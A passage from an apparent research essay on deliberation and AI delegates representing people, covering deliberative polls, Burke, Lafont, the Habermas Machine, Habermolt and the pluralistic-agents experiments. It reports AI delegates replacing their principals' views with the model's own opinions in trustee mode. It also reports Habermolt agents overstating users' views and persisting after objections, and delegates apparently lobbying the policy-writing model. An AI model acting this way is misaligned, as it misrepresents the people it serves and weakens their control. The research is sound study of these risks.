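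Sahrani (2025) reran these simulations in a master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*. No cycles survived when bias was below 0.73. Between 0.73 and 0.85, with the distance measure used here, groups that started without a cycle could acquire one. Sahrani notes that people in this model announce rankings without giving reasons, so they have no way to reach a shared view of what is at stake. In an extended model, people also exchanged beliefs about where each option stood on several issues, and discussion could then reduce cycles. The simulations therefore count against the idea that any exchange of opinions produces coherent votes, but they provide little evidence about the effects of exchanging arguments.

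Speaking order matters in the same kind of model. Rad, Braun and Roy simulated groups of 3 to 99 people in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the group's final one as anyone else's in about 36 per cent of runs, compared with about 8 per cent for an ordinary member. Having the most influence over listeners helped in a group of three but hardly at all in a large one. The first speaker has an advantage even though nobody in the model reasons badly, because everyone else has already moved a little by the time they speak. This is another reason for a value parliament to run its debates in several orders.

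### Mixed groups and like-minded ones

In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a deliberative poll, America in One Room. They spent a long weekend discussing the economy, health care, immigration, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 only answered the questionnaires. On the questions that divided the parties most, participants moved towards the centre, and conservatives moved the furthest. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40. Participants came to think better of their political opponents.

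Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and reported the results in 2024. Participants were more engaged in politics and more likely to vote than the control group. Support for Joe Biden had also risen among them, especially among moderates and people who had paid little attention to politics before. An even-handed discussion can shift support toward one candidate, though a critic could see the shift as a sign that the weekend was biased.

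*Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (Fishkin, 2025) uses this kind of evidence to argue that deliberation can reduce polarisation. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) agrees but notes that the method needs trained facilitators, careful sampling, a venue and payments to participants, which limits even well-funded polls to a few hundred people.

Sahrani used the 2019 data to check who persuaded whom. The extended model predicted each participant's final opinions from those of their group, but for individuals it did worse than assuming that nobody had changed their opinions. Its errors were larger when it gave better-informed people more influence than when it based influence on how much others trusted a person. This suggests that knowing more did not make people more persuasive. But the evidence is thin, because only 247 participants answered every question and the knowledge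 test covered government institutions, not the issues under discussion.

Discussion had the opposite effect in a Colorado experiment that David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie described in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited about sixty people, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and put them in ten small groups with others from the same city. The groups discussed a treaty on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Members gave their views anonymously before and after the discussion, so they weren't just being polite.

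Psychologists call this group polarisation, and part of it requires no bad reasoning. Suppose each of six people knows two arguments for the treaty that the others have not thought of, and one of them also knows an argument against it. Everyone arrives with two arguments in favour and leaves with twelve in favour and one against, so we would expect them to become more confident. The pressure to conform that worried Elster can push them further in the same direction.

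Mixed membership is the most obvious difference between the groups that became more moderate and those that polarised. People in a mixed group hear arguments that their own side would not have thought of. But the deliberative polls also had moderators, briefing materials that covered both sides and experts who disagreed, and the Colorado groups had none of these. List and colleagues leave it to future studies to separate the effects of small-group discussion from those of the sessions with experts. Until somebody varies these features one at a time, a designer who wants the moderating effect should probably copy all of them. Letting delegates with similar values caucus before a debate would repeat the Colorado design.

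Balance also depends on whoever prepares the materials. A later poll by Fishkin's team asked people about reforms to democracy itself, such as ranked-choice voting and nonpartisan primaries. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* reports that liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the list of proposals. That was a sensible precaution, but the list would still have omitted anything neither group thought of. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue more generally that participants in deliberative polls still choose from options that someone else has fixed.

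### Juries that can talk

Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed that jurors with different standards of proof may have reason to lie to one another. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested what people do in a similar situation. Groups of nine had to decide whether the experimenters had chosen a red jar or a blue one. Each member privately saw one ball from the jar, and its colour matched the jar's 70 per cent of the time. Goeree and Yariv varied whether the members' interests agreed or conflicted, whether the group needed a simple majority, two thirds or unanimity, and whether members could exchange messages before they voted.

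Nine people who share what they saw and choose the more common colour will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If red requires a unanimous vote, and they can't talk and each vote for the colour they saw, they will choose red only 4 per cent of the time when the jar is red. The voting rule should therefore matter much more for groups that can't talk than for groups that have pooled their information and can vote together.

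This is roughly what happened. Without messages, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes. With messages, the differences shrank and the groups made better decisions under every rule. Members generally told the whole group truthfully what they had seen.

People in the experiment were more honest than a theorist might fear, which is encouraging for anyone who wants delegates to correct one another's factual beliefs. But the experimenters paid people according to fixed schedules, so the discussion could not have changed what anyone wanted. The stakes were also small, and a negotiator protecting a whole community's interests might be more willing to lie.

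### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system that does part of a mediator's work, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The rule produces a winner even if majority preferences form a cycle. Members then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses them to revise it.

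The experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' positions on the questions also moved closer together, by about eight percentage points on the researchers' measure of agreement. Tessler and colleagues got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

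Fifty-six per cent is a modest lead, and the human mediators were lay people, so professionals might have done better. The participants never spoke to one another. They read a text that a system had chosen because it predicted they would like it, and a text can win approval by being vague, as the compromise between Fanfani and Togliatti did. However, Tessler and colleagues found that successful revisions incorporated dissenters' criticisms while keeping to the majority's position. It would be useful to know whether people who endorsed the same statement would also agree on how to act on it.

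Later writers have mostly worried about how people will use such systems. Revel and Pénigaud think that most of these systems ask participants to reflect very little. They want language models to report irreconcilable tensions as well as common ground, and groups to treat the result as guidance rather than a binding decision. Enríquez and colleagues warn that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views, which are already scarce in the text the models learn from. They favour AI that helps people deliberate but leaves the judgement to them. In these proposals, as in the experiments, people take part themselves, whereas a value parliament would have AI delegates argue for them.

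### Whether the new views are better

Researchers have measured whether discussion makes people better informed, more coherent, friendlier to their opponents and more likely to vote. None of them has measured whether it gives people better values, and it is hard to see how they could. Goeree and Yariv could check their participants' decisions because they knew which jar was the right one, but nobody has a known right answer to check against on immigration or the monarchy.

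A group can move towards the centre without questioning an assumption its members share. In 1800, a balanced panel on who should vote would probably have heard from people who wanted a higher property qualification and people who wanted a lower one. Its members might have become more moderate and respectful while still taking it for granted that women should not vote.

It is also hard to tell whether the participants changed their values or only their beliefs about how to achieve what they already wanted. Three of the Texas polls give the best evidence on this because they asked people to rank goals as well as policies, and the top goal changed in all three. At SWEPCO, it changed from using renewable resources to avoiding dependence on any one resource. Both goals are largely means to something else, so new information could explain the change.

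The poll for another utility, WTU, is more troubling. Before the weekend, participants' top priority was meeting everyone's basic electricity needs. Afterwards it was securing an adequate supply for the present and the future. They may have learned that without enough supply nobody's needs would be met, or they may have come to care less about people who struggle to pay their bills. The questionnaires don't show which happened. Someone who gives priority to the poor might reasonably think the participants' first answer was better.

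## Whether a delegate may change its position without its principal

Participants in the Texas polls changed only their own minds. Suppose each had instead come as the delegate of a thousand customers who stayed at home. When the group at WTU stopped putting everyone's basic needs first, those customers would have had no part in the change, and many might have opposed it.

The canteen could face the same problem. Forty diners want pork pie, and each has a delegate. During the debate somebody makes a strong case that a pig's suffering matters, and thirty of the delegates accept it and vote for curry. The pie now has only ten votes in the parliament, though all forty diners, who didn't hear the debate, still want it. A diner can complain that his delegate no longer speaks for him, and the delegate can answer that the diner would have changed his mind too if he had been there. That may well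 be true, but neither of them can be sure.

### Instructions and judgement

In November 1774 the voters of Bristol elected two members of Parliament. One promised to let the voters' will govern his own. The other, Edmund Burke, refused to do so in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given when the poll closed. He said that a representative should always hear his voters' opinions and take them seriously, but that if he gives up his own judgement to them, "he betrays, instead of serving you".

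Burke gave two main reasons why a representative should not be bound by his constituents' instructions. He argued that lawmaking is a matter of reason, and that it makes no sense for one group to discuss a question and another, three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments, to settle it. He also thought that Parliament was an assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests.

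Political theorists call a representative like Burke a trustee and one who votes as the voters say a delegate. In an assembly where every member is called a delegate, "bound delegate" is a clearer name for the second kind. Burke's idea of a single national interest fits a value parliament badly, because its designers want members to represent conflicting values. But his point about discussion does apply. If every delegate must vote as its principal last instructed, delegates can still trade votes, but no argument can affect the result.

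Bristol's voters could also remove Burke, but they had to wait six years for an election. He gave up the seat in 1780, having lost support in the city partly because he backed freer trade with Ireland. A principal could replace an AI delegate the same day, provided he noticed what it had done.

Most European parliaments have sided with Burke. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2016), members of national parliaments in the Council's member states hold a free mandate, meaning that neither voters nor parties can legally bind them to instructions. Members of the European Parliament may not take binding instructions either. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council on constitutional law, repeats in its *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* its view that the ban on such instructions, known as imperative mandates, is a "cornerstone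 of European democratic constitutionalism". The Commission would extend the ban to mayors and councillors, because it thinks the ban follows from representative and deliberative democracy at every level.

The ban protects members from their parties as well as their voters. Serbia's 2006 constitution lets deputies irrevocably put their seats at their party's disposal. The Venice Commission and ODIHR, an international election-monitoring office, called for the provision's removal in their *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework governing the functioning of democratic institutions*. Elsewhere, party discipline can have much the same effect without such a clause, as PACE acknowledges.

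A member who is legally free to change his mind may still be afraid to do it in front of his voters, which is why Madison valued the secrecy of the Philadelphia convention. He did not assume that representatives would use their freedom well, and warned in *The Federalist* that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". As a further safeguard, the convention's text had no force until the states ratified it. Delaware had told its delegates not to give up the rule that each state had one vote. They signed a constitution that gave the states equal votes only in the Senate, and Delaware's ratifying convention then approved it unanimously.

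### Lafont's objection

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, considers citizens who, unlike Burke's voters, have not chosen their representatives. Some theorists would let a deliberative poll or a similar panel of randomly selected people make binding decisions. They argue that the panel mirrors the public and that discussion filters out its members' ignorance and mistakes.

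Lafont replies that the panel's members think what the public thinks when they arrive, but the weekend of discussion is meant to change their views and often does. They can then no longer claim to speak for the public on the grounds that they resemble it. A citizen outside the panel cannot assume that she would have joined its majority either, because the minority read the same material, took part in the same discussions and reached the opposite conclusion. She might reasonably trust Oxfam's advice on poverty because she shares its aims, but she could not then also trust opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce, and a panel's majority could turn out to resemble either. If she reads the panel's reasons and agrees with them, she is trusting her own judgement and no longer needs to defer to the panel.

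Defenders of panels answer that a government has to follow some majority, and that an informed one is better, just as a jury should vote after the trial rather than before it. When Japan considered replacing its state pension with individual investment funds in 2011, support for the plan among participants in a deliberative poll fell from 69 per cent to 29 per cent, largely because they came to see how much risk they would carry in retirement.

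These figures also give some idea of what a supporter who stayed at home would have concluded had she taken part. At least 40 of every 69 initial supporters, or 58 per cent, must have changed their minds, so she probably would have too. But a panel can reverse its verdict with far fewer people switching. If support falls from 60 to 40 per cent because 20 people in every hundred switch, two thirds of the original supporters still hold their view, so the new majority is a poor guide to what any one supporter would have concluded.

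People also follow a doctor's advice without checking it, and without being thought foolish. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) answers critics who raise points of this kind by distinguishing several meanings of "blind" deference. A patient who knows nothing about medicine may still have good reason to expect the doctor to choose what he would choose if he understood it. Lafont does not object to that. She calls deference politically blind when someone has no reason to expect the other person's decisions to match those he would make with the relevant information, given his own interests and values. Mansbridge, as Lafont reads her, thinks that citizens who freely hand over a decision and can take it back are not deferring blindly. Lafont disagrees, because people who authorised a dictator would not be living in a democracy merely because they could change their minds later.

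Lafont adds in an earlier chapter, *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, that even a doctor whose expertise nobody doubts must ask the patient's permission, because the patient bears the risk. Someone else may know better than I do what is good for me, but they cannot consent on my behalf.

Lafont's distinction is useful for a value parliament, where each delegate answers to a particular principal. A diner who knows nothing about clams can sensibly rely on a delegate who has studied them and shares his values. If the delegate's values change, the diner loses his main reason to expect it to decide as he would. Lafont still wants panels to publish conclusions that differ from public opinion, so that minorities can use them to reopen a debate. A persuaded delegate could likewise take the argument that changed its mind back to its principal.

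### What a digital representative must reproduce

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give a formal account of when a language model represents a person. They describe a discussion in which, at each step, the participants say something and a mechanism, such as a mediator, uses their statements to produce the next stage. The last stage is the outcome. Each participant has fixed preferences over outcomes and a behaviour, meaning the probability that they say each possible thing in each situation.

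A model could represent someone by copying this behaviour exactly. Jarrett and colleagues think that this asks for too much, because many features of how a person talks have no effect on the result. Judging each remark separately can also miss something, since small differences may grow over several rounds. They therefore compare the outcomes. A model is a good representative if the group reaches outcomes that are worth as much, on average, as those it would have reached with the person taking part. The measure is the largest gap, over a chosen set of mechanisms and ways of valuing outcomes, between

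the expected value of the outcome when the people speak for themselves

and

the expected value of the outcome when models speak for them

A gap of zero means perfect representation.

A person's behaviour here includes how they would respond to what has already happened in the discussion. If a diner would give way on hearing the case for pigs, a faithful representative must give way at the same point, because holding out for pie could change the result. Under this definition, the delegate does what the principal would do if he were present. But the definition assumes that his preferences over outcomes stay the same throughout, so it fits a diner who changes his vote on learning a fact better than one whose idea of a good outcome changes during the discussion. For the second diner, it doesn't settle whether to judge the outcome by his old idea or his new one.

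If the delegate should match its principal's current views, anyone can check its vote by asking him, but if it should match the views he would hold after the discussion, it has to predict his response to arguments he has not heard. This is a limited version of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, covering one debate instead of a lifetime of growing up. It is still difficult, as Sahrani's poor predictions for individuals at the 2019 deliberative poll suggest.

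Jarrett and colleagues tested part of their account on data from the research behind the Habermas Machine. The data covered 1,662 discussions, each among three to five people in Britain. The researchers trained two language models to write the critique a participant would make of the system's draft statement, given the question, the draft and that person's opinion. They then tested the models on 462 people whose writing the models had not seen. In one discussion, a participant accepted some tax on wealth but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger model's critique made the same point, while the smaller model's only praised the draft for capturing the nuances.

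When untrained models replaced the participants, the revised statements scored worse on predicted agreement, but trained models caused little or no loss. However, replacing only one person's critique had less effect on the final statement, apparently because the mediator ignored outlying critiques. A representative can therefore do well on an outcome test because the group would have ignored the principal anyway. The formal measure guards against this by taking the worst case over many mechanisms, but the experiment used only one, and another model supplied the agreement scores. Participants also never saw each other's opinions or critiques, so the experiment did not test whether a model can identify which arguments from other people would change its principal's mind.

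### When a model judges what is good for people

A trustee needs a view of what would be good for the principal. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a language model supplies that view. They had GPT-4o write biographies of a hundred imaginary Americans. They then asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, to vote on policies for these people.

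In the bound-delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In one version of the trustee condition, it scored a yes vote and a no vote from 0 to 100 for their effect on the person in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then calculated a total for each vote:

score for years 0–5 + α × score for years 5–10 + α² × score for years 10–15, and so on up to α⁵

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a model scores a limit on carbon emissions at 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 over the six periods, and having no limit at 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 35. If α is 1, the limit wins 330 to 285. If α is 0.5, it loses by about 77 to 109. In another version, the model gave only a short-term and a long-term score for each vote.

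The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without any biography. On contested questions such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustee votes that gave the long term most weight agreed with this opinion more often than the predicted votes did. Agreement rose from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet, from 65 to 78 for Claude Haiku, from 63 to 83 for GPT-4o and from 62 to 73 for GPT-4o mini. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The change was much larger for some imaginary voters than for others.

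| Imaginary voters | Predicted votes that matched the model's opinion | Long-term trustee votes that did |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

If forty principals in a value parliament resembled the Republican biographies, about 8 of their delegates would vote with the model's own opinion under the bound rule and about 25 under the trustee rule. The additional 17 or so would do this without anyone having to persuade them.

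Trustee votes looked better on five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination, free trade and water fluoridation. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and among Republican biographies, agreement with the experts on these subjects rose from 68 to 87 per cent. The one exception was GPT-4o mini, whose agreement with the experts on tariffs fell from 64 to 3 per cent, which Fulay and colleagues attribute to unstable answers that depended on how they phrased the policy. But the models' own opinions matched the experts' on all five subjects, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the models weighed the evidence on the person's behalf or drifted towards their own opinions, as they did on immigration.

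The voters were invented, so the researchers could not ask them whether the predicted votes were accurate or the trustee votes served them well. The four models are also old. The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap between predicted and trustee votes, which is some reason not to assume that better models will be more neutral trustees. Fulay and colleagues think users should know if a system is going to act as a trustee.

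### Four rules

A designer could let delegates change their positions in four ways. The canteen example shows how they differ. One diner picked the clam linguine because he believes clams feel nothing, but his delegate has good evidence that they feel pain. Another wants the pork pie because he doesn't care about pigs, and his delegate becomes convinced that he should.

| Rule | Delegate of the linguine diner | Delegate of the pie diner |
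|---|---|---|
| No updating | votes for linguine | votes for pie |
| Updating on facts only | votes for another dish | votes for pie |
| Updating on values with ratification | votes for another dish | asks him, and votes for pie unless he agrees |
| Full discretion | votes for another dish | votes for curry |

**No updating** makes a delegate's vote predictable and, like pure bargaining, protects it from persuasion. It may do little harm on questions that people have argued about for decades, since the deliberative polls did little to reorganise people's rankings on such subjects. But it is hard to call the delegate loyal to the linguine diner, who ends up with a dish he would have refused if he had known what the delegate knew.

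**Updating on facts only** gives the linguine diner what he would want. The delegate must know why he wants the linguine, so it needs a record of his reasons as well as his choices. Anyone can then check a change of vote against the recorded reasons and the new fact. This rule also fits Lafont's distinction, because the diner still has reason to expect the delegate to decide as he would.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a fact. Whether clams feel pain depends partly on what one is willing to call pain. A delegate that wanted to change sides could also present a moral conclusion as a factual discovery. If a delegate drops its principal's belief about vaccines because scientists disagree, a principal who rejects the experts may feel as betrayed as he would by a change of values. The rule also doesn't resolve inconsistencies in a principal's views, so a delegate could not use it to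 choose for the diner who counts all animal deaths equally but votes for clams.

**Ratification** handles that case by having the delegate ask him. A delegate that finds an argument convincing reports this to its principal, and changes its vote if the principal is convinced too. This lets the delegate act on the argument while respecting Lafont's point that nobody else can give the principal's consent. Users of Habermolt, an experimental platform where AI agents debate on people's behalf, can already correct their agents.

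The weakness of requiring the principal's approval is that the principal has less information than the delegate did. Lafont describes the same problem for panels. If the public must approve a panel's recommendations without knowing its reasons, people will vote on their original opinions, and the gains from the discussion will be lost. If the delegate explains the reasons, it chooses which ones to include and how to word them, much as GPT-4 wrote the stories for Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph. It would help if the principal also heard from a delegate who was not convinced. Counting silence as a refusal would help too, since otherwise busy people would approve changes they had never read about.

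Ratification is also slow, and it makes deals more likely to fail. If an agreement needs the consent of ten principals, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of consenting, it has about a 35 per cent chance of passing. A parliament could require ratification only for important decisions and changes in basic values, and let delegates settle the rest under their existing instructions.

**Full discretion**, Burke's position, has more in its favor than the results in *From Delegates to Trustees* suggest. It suits a principal who wants whatever is best, or who has no view yet on a new question. He could set limits and replace the delegate if he disliked the outcome.

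Lafont would say that deferring to such a delegate is still blind, even if the principal chose it freely. Her comparison with a dictator seems too strong for one person who hands over one vote, because the other principals keep theirs. It fits much better if many principals give their delegates discretion and those delegates all run on the same model. Fulay and colleagues warn that trustee systems could concentrate decisions in the hands of the companies that supply the models, and a hundred delegates in a parliament might all hold the same opinion if they run on one model. Delegates that never change their positions can also exploit those that update freely.

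Principals need not all choose the same rule, or the same one for every question. A diner might give his delegate full discretion over vegetables and none over meat. If he doesn't choose a rule, the safest default seems to be to let the delegate update on facts but require the diner to ratify changes of value. A mistake under that rule mostly causes delay, while the other rules can leave him with a vote he would have rejected and no chance to object.

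### Whether to delegate at all

All four rules assume that someone other than the principal should do the arguing. Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI to leave the judgement to people, argue that people gain from deliberation because they do it themselves. They have to justify their views to their opponents, and may come to understand those opponents as they do. A system that reached agreement without this process might produce a text that everyone could accept, but people would have less reason to regard that text as binding.

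Enríquez and colleagues also worry that citizens who leave their opinions to a language model may reason less well and end up with less coherent preferences. This would be a particular problem for a value parliament, since a delegate that weakens its principal's ability to form views gradually erodes the views it is supposed to represent. Enríquez and colleagues suggest making AI help optional, offering several options instead of one recommendation, and requiring people to check what the system writes for them. They also cite experiments on liquid democracy, in which voters may pass their votes to someone they trust. Delegation did worse than both having everyone vote and letting people abstain, partly because participants found it hard to tell who would make a good delegate.

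Revel and Pénigaud would treat such systems' results only as guidance because they think no procedure can simply read off a group's will. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. Jarrett and colleagues similarly limit the role of their own representatives. They built these models to simulate discussions, so that researchers could improve a procedure before using it with people, and they do not want such models to replace human accountability. They trained the models to imitate people, including their biases, rather than to be accurate.

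The case for delegation starts from the fact that people cannot take part in every decision that affects them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* points out that representative democracy exists for this reason, and imagines a proxy that follows every issue on the ballot and votes as its owner would. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, which describes how two research fellows built the Habermolt platform, gives the example of a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase while most tenants are absent and hope that somebody on the committee will speak for them. The platform's research paper, *HABERMOLT*, argues that AI systems that only mediate between people still take up a lot of each user's time, but concedes that delegating the deliberation itself creates problems that researchers do not yet understand well.

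The objection is strongest when a delegate replaces someone who would otherwise have attended. A tenant who sends an AI system to a meeting he used to go to loses the practice of arguing with his neighbours, and they lose the chance to persuade him. Neither loss occurs if the tenant works nights and has never been to a meeting. A delegate that asks before changing its position would tell him at least the arguments that persuaded it, so he would hear more of the discussion than he does now.

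## Experiments with AI delegates that argue for people

A delegate that acts while its principal is away needs a way to learn the principal's views, and the principal needs a way to find out what the delegate did. Habermolt, a platform that members of the public have used for 140 debates, mostly on political and social questions, provides both. Its research paper, *HABERMOLT*, reports how well the delegates did.

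### Habermolt

A new user first chats with an agent, a language model instructed to keep the conversation casual and ask one question at a time. When the user mentions something they care about, the agent adds it to its memory, a page of free text that it takes into every later debate. The user can send the agent into a particular debate, in which case it first interviews them on the topic. Alternatively, the user can set a "heartbeat", which runs the agent at regular intervals to look through the open debates and join those its memory seems to cover.

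When an agent joins a debate, it writes a short opinion for its user. It works from the memory without reading the other opinions, and its instructions tell it to put the user's position in the first sentence and avoid hedges such as "however". The agents can then read everyone's opinions, and any agent may propose a statement for the whole group to endorse. Each agent ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user's values, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs. Debates have no fixed end, so an agent can add a statement later. The platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents look again.

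Users can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent wrote, and the platform then recounts the votes. Once a week it emails each user about the recent action by their agent that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

The researchers measured how alike the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory, without consulting the user, had a mean similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had substantial memories to draw on.

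A longer memory didn't make an opinion more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, also produced opinions with a similarity of 0.747. The researchers suspect that language models tend to give a standard answer to questions like these, whatever they know about the user. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete one may have more unusual views, which could explain part of the gap. Differences among users don't explain the 36 identical openings as easily.

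In a value parliament, this sameness would cause harm before the debate began. Each group would have the right number of seats, but delegates for people with different views would arrive with much the same arguments. Rules about when a delegate may change its position would not help.

Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on Habermolt, only 8 ever revised one. Habermolt treats silence as consent, so the agent's version stood for the other 83, some of whom may have been happy with it. The few corrections show that agents often overstated their users' views. One user, for example, changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting". Another objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

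The platform also can't distinguish a user who is correcting a delegate that misrepresented them from one who has changed their mind after reading the debate, which is what deliberation is supposed to achieve. A correction to the memory affects only future debates, so the more debates an agent has joined, the more old opinions its user would have to find and fix by hand.

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two other models as judges. The platform's own vote produced the statements that best fitted the users' views, but a statement that most agents can accept tends to be general. A single model told to be specific wrote the statements that a policymaker could most easily act on. On a five-point scale of how easy they were to act on, the two judges gave these statements 3.9 and 2.9, and the voted statements 2.2 and 1.5.

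### Pluralistic agents

Unlike Habermolt's agents, the agents in a system tested by Google DeepMind reply to one another. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which each "pluralistic agent" is an AI delegate that speaks for one person. The agent first interviews that person, asking an opening question and two follow-ups. Five agents then meet in a text chat under aliases, and each sends one message per round. After every round, a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafts a policy that reflects what they said.

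The rules for changing position fall somewhere in the middle of the range a designer might choose for a value parliament. An agent may adjust what it argues for, especially if the discussion shows that one of its principal's reasons was wrong. It cannot accept or reject a proposal on the principal's behalf or claim that the principal has changed his mind, though it can say what he might think. In the study with real people, agents were also instructed to change their minds when the arguments warranted it, with no distinction between facts and values.

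In the first experiment, the agents represented simulated people and wrote rules for "AI swarms", groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. All 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, but they also found it 69 per cent of the time in the policy of a group they had no part in. Few people have firm views on swarms, and language models wrote both the simulated people's life stories and the delegates' speeches, so there may have been little disagreement to discover.

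The researchers therefore had each group of agents divide a fixed budget among four competing priorities. On privacy, for example, the choices were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data and payment for its use. The researchers ran 6,000 of these discussions and kept 5,947, excluding those in which a model refused to discuss biological research.

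The influence score is 100 minus half the total difference between the final budget and the one the simulated person wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the score is 90.

The researchers randomly varied six things, including how long the agents' messages were, how cooperative the agents were and when they spoke. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their principal's preferred percentages or spoke later in the round. Claude Opus 5 was the most influential of the five underlying models and Mistral Large the least. A second run of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, gave similar results and an estimate of each effect's size.

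| Change to the delegate | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | +0.36 |
| one step less cooperative, on a ten-point scale | +0.34 |
| states the principal's percentages | +2.45 |
| asks for more than the principal wants | +2.12 |
| speaks one place later | +0.44 |
| one step more analytical, on a ten-point scale | no significant effect |

In the second run, the average score was 75.0 for people with a delegate in the group and 68.8 for people whose delegates were in other groups. Having a delegate in the group therefore raised the score by about six points. If the effect of length is steady, writing 100 words instead of 5 raised it by about 3.4 points, more than half as much.

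The most analytical agents built step-by-step arguments with evidence, and the least analytical made simple appeals to emotion and identity. Neither style won more money. This result concerns only style, so good reasons may still have had an effect, but it isn't what we would expect if the delegates were mainly persuading one another.

The Policy Writer's role suggests a simpler explanation. It had to turn a transcript into percentages, and explicit numbers, long messages and recent messages would have been easiest to use. The delegates may have been lobbying the Policy Writer more than arguing with one another. The score can't distinguish lobbying from arguing because it compares only the person's wishes with the final budget.

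### What the people they spoke for thought

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans for a study with preregistered hypotheses. Each person worked on three budgets in random order, using a different method for each. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, an AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own.

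People preferred taking part in person, rating their satisfaction with it 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. The study's headline result is that delegates closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single AI and taking part in person for satisfaction, and 82 per cent for fairness. On a standard satisfaction questionnaire, delegates scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and taking part scored 0.38 above it, which gives the 68 per cent. On a questionnaire about fair procedure, the differences were about 0.25 and 0.30, which gives the 82 per cent, and the remaining gap between delegates and taking part was small enough to be chance.

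The fairness result is encouraging, but the satisfaction figure depends on the measure. The same calculation gives 58 per cent for the ratings from 1 to 10 and 40 per cent for the ratings people gave during the process. Taking part also meant talking to AI agents, so the study can't show how delegates compare with a meeting of neighbours. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them about that comparison.

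Before and after each process, participants also divided the budget as they personally thought best. Their answers moved by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part themselves, and by 13.9 points when a delegate spoke for them. Some of this movement would probably have happened anyway, because people don't always answer a new question the same way twice, so the 1.5-point difference between the two is more informative. It supports the view of Enríquez and colleagues that people gain something from doing their own deliberating, but it is small.

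Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents liked delegation more, relative to taking part themselves. This is a problem for anyone running such a system, because a person does better with a stubborn delegate, but if everyone tells their delegate to be stubborn, the advantage disappears and no delegate can be persuaded. Eighty per cent of participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate the process.

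### Drifting towards the model's own opinion

The sameness in Habermolt appeared before any discussion. Discussion can add to it by pulling agents from the views they are supposed to represent towards those the model would produce without instructions.

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, using GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all long superseded. They gave 40 agents Republican life stories and 40 Democratic ones, and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Another agent's only instruction was "You are an American", so its answers showed the model's own leaning. Before the debate and after each round, the agents privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

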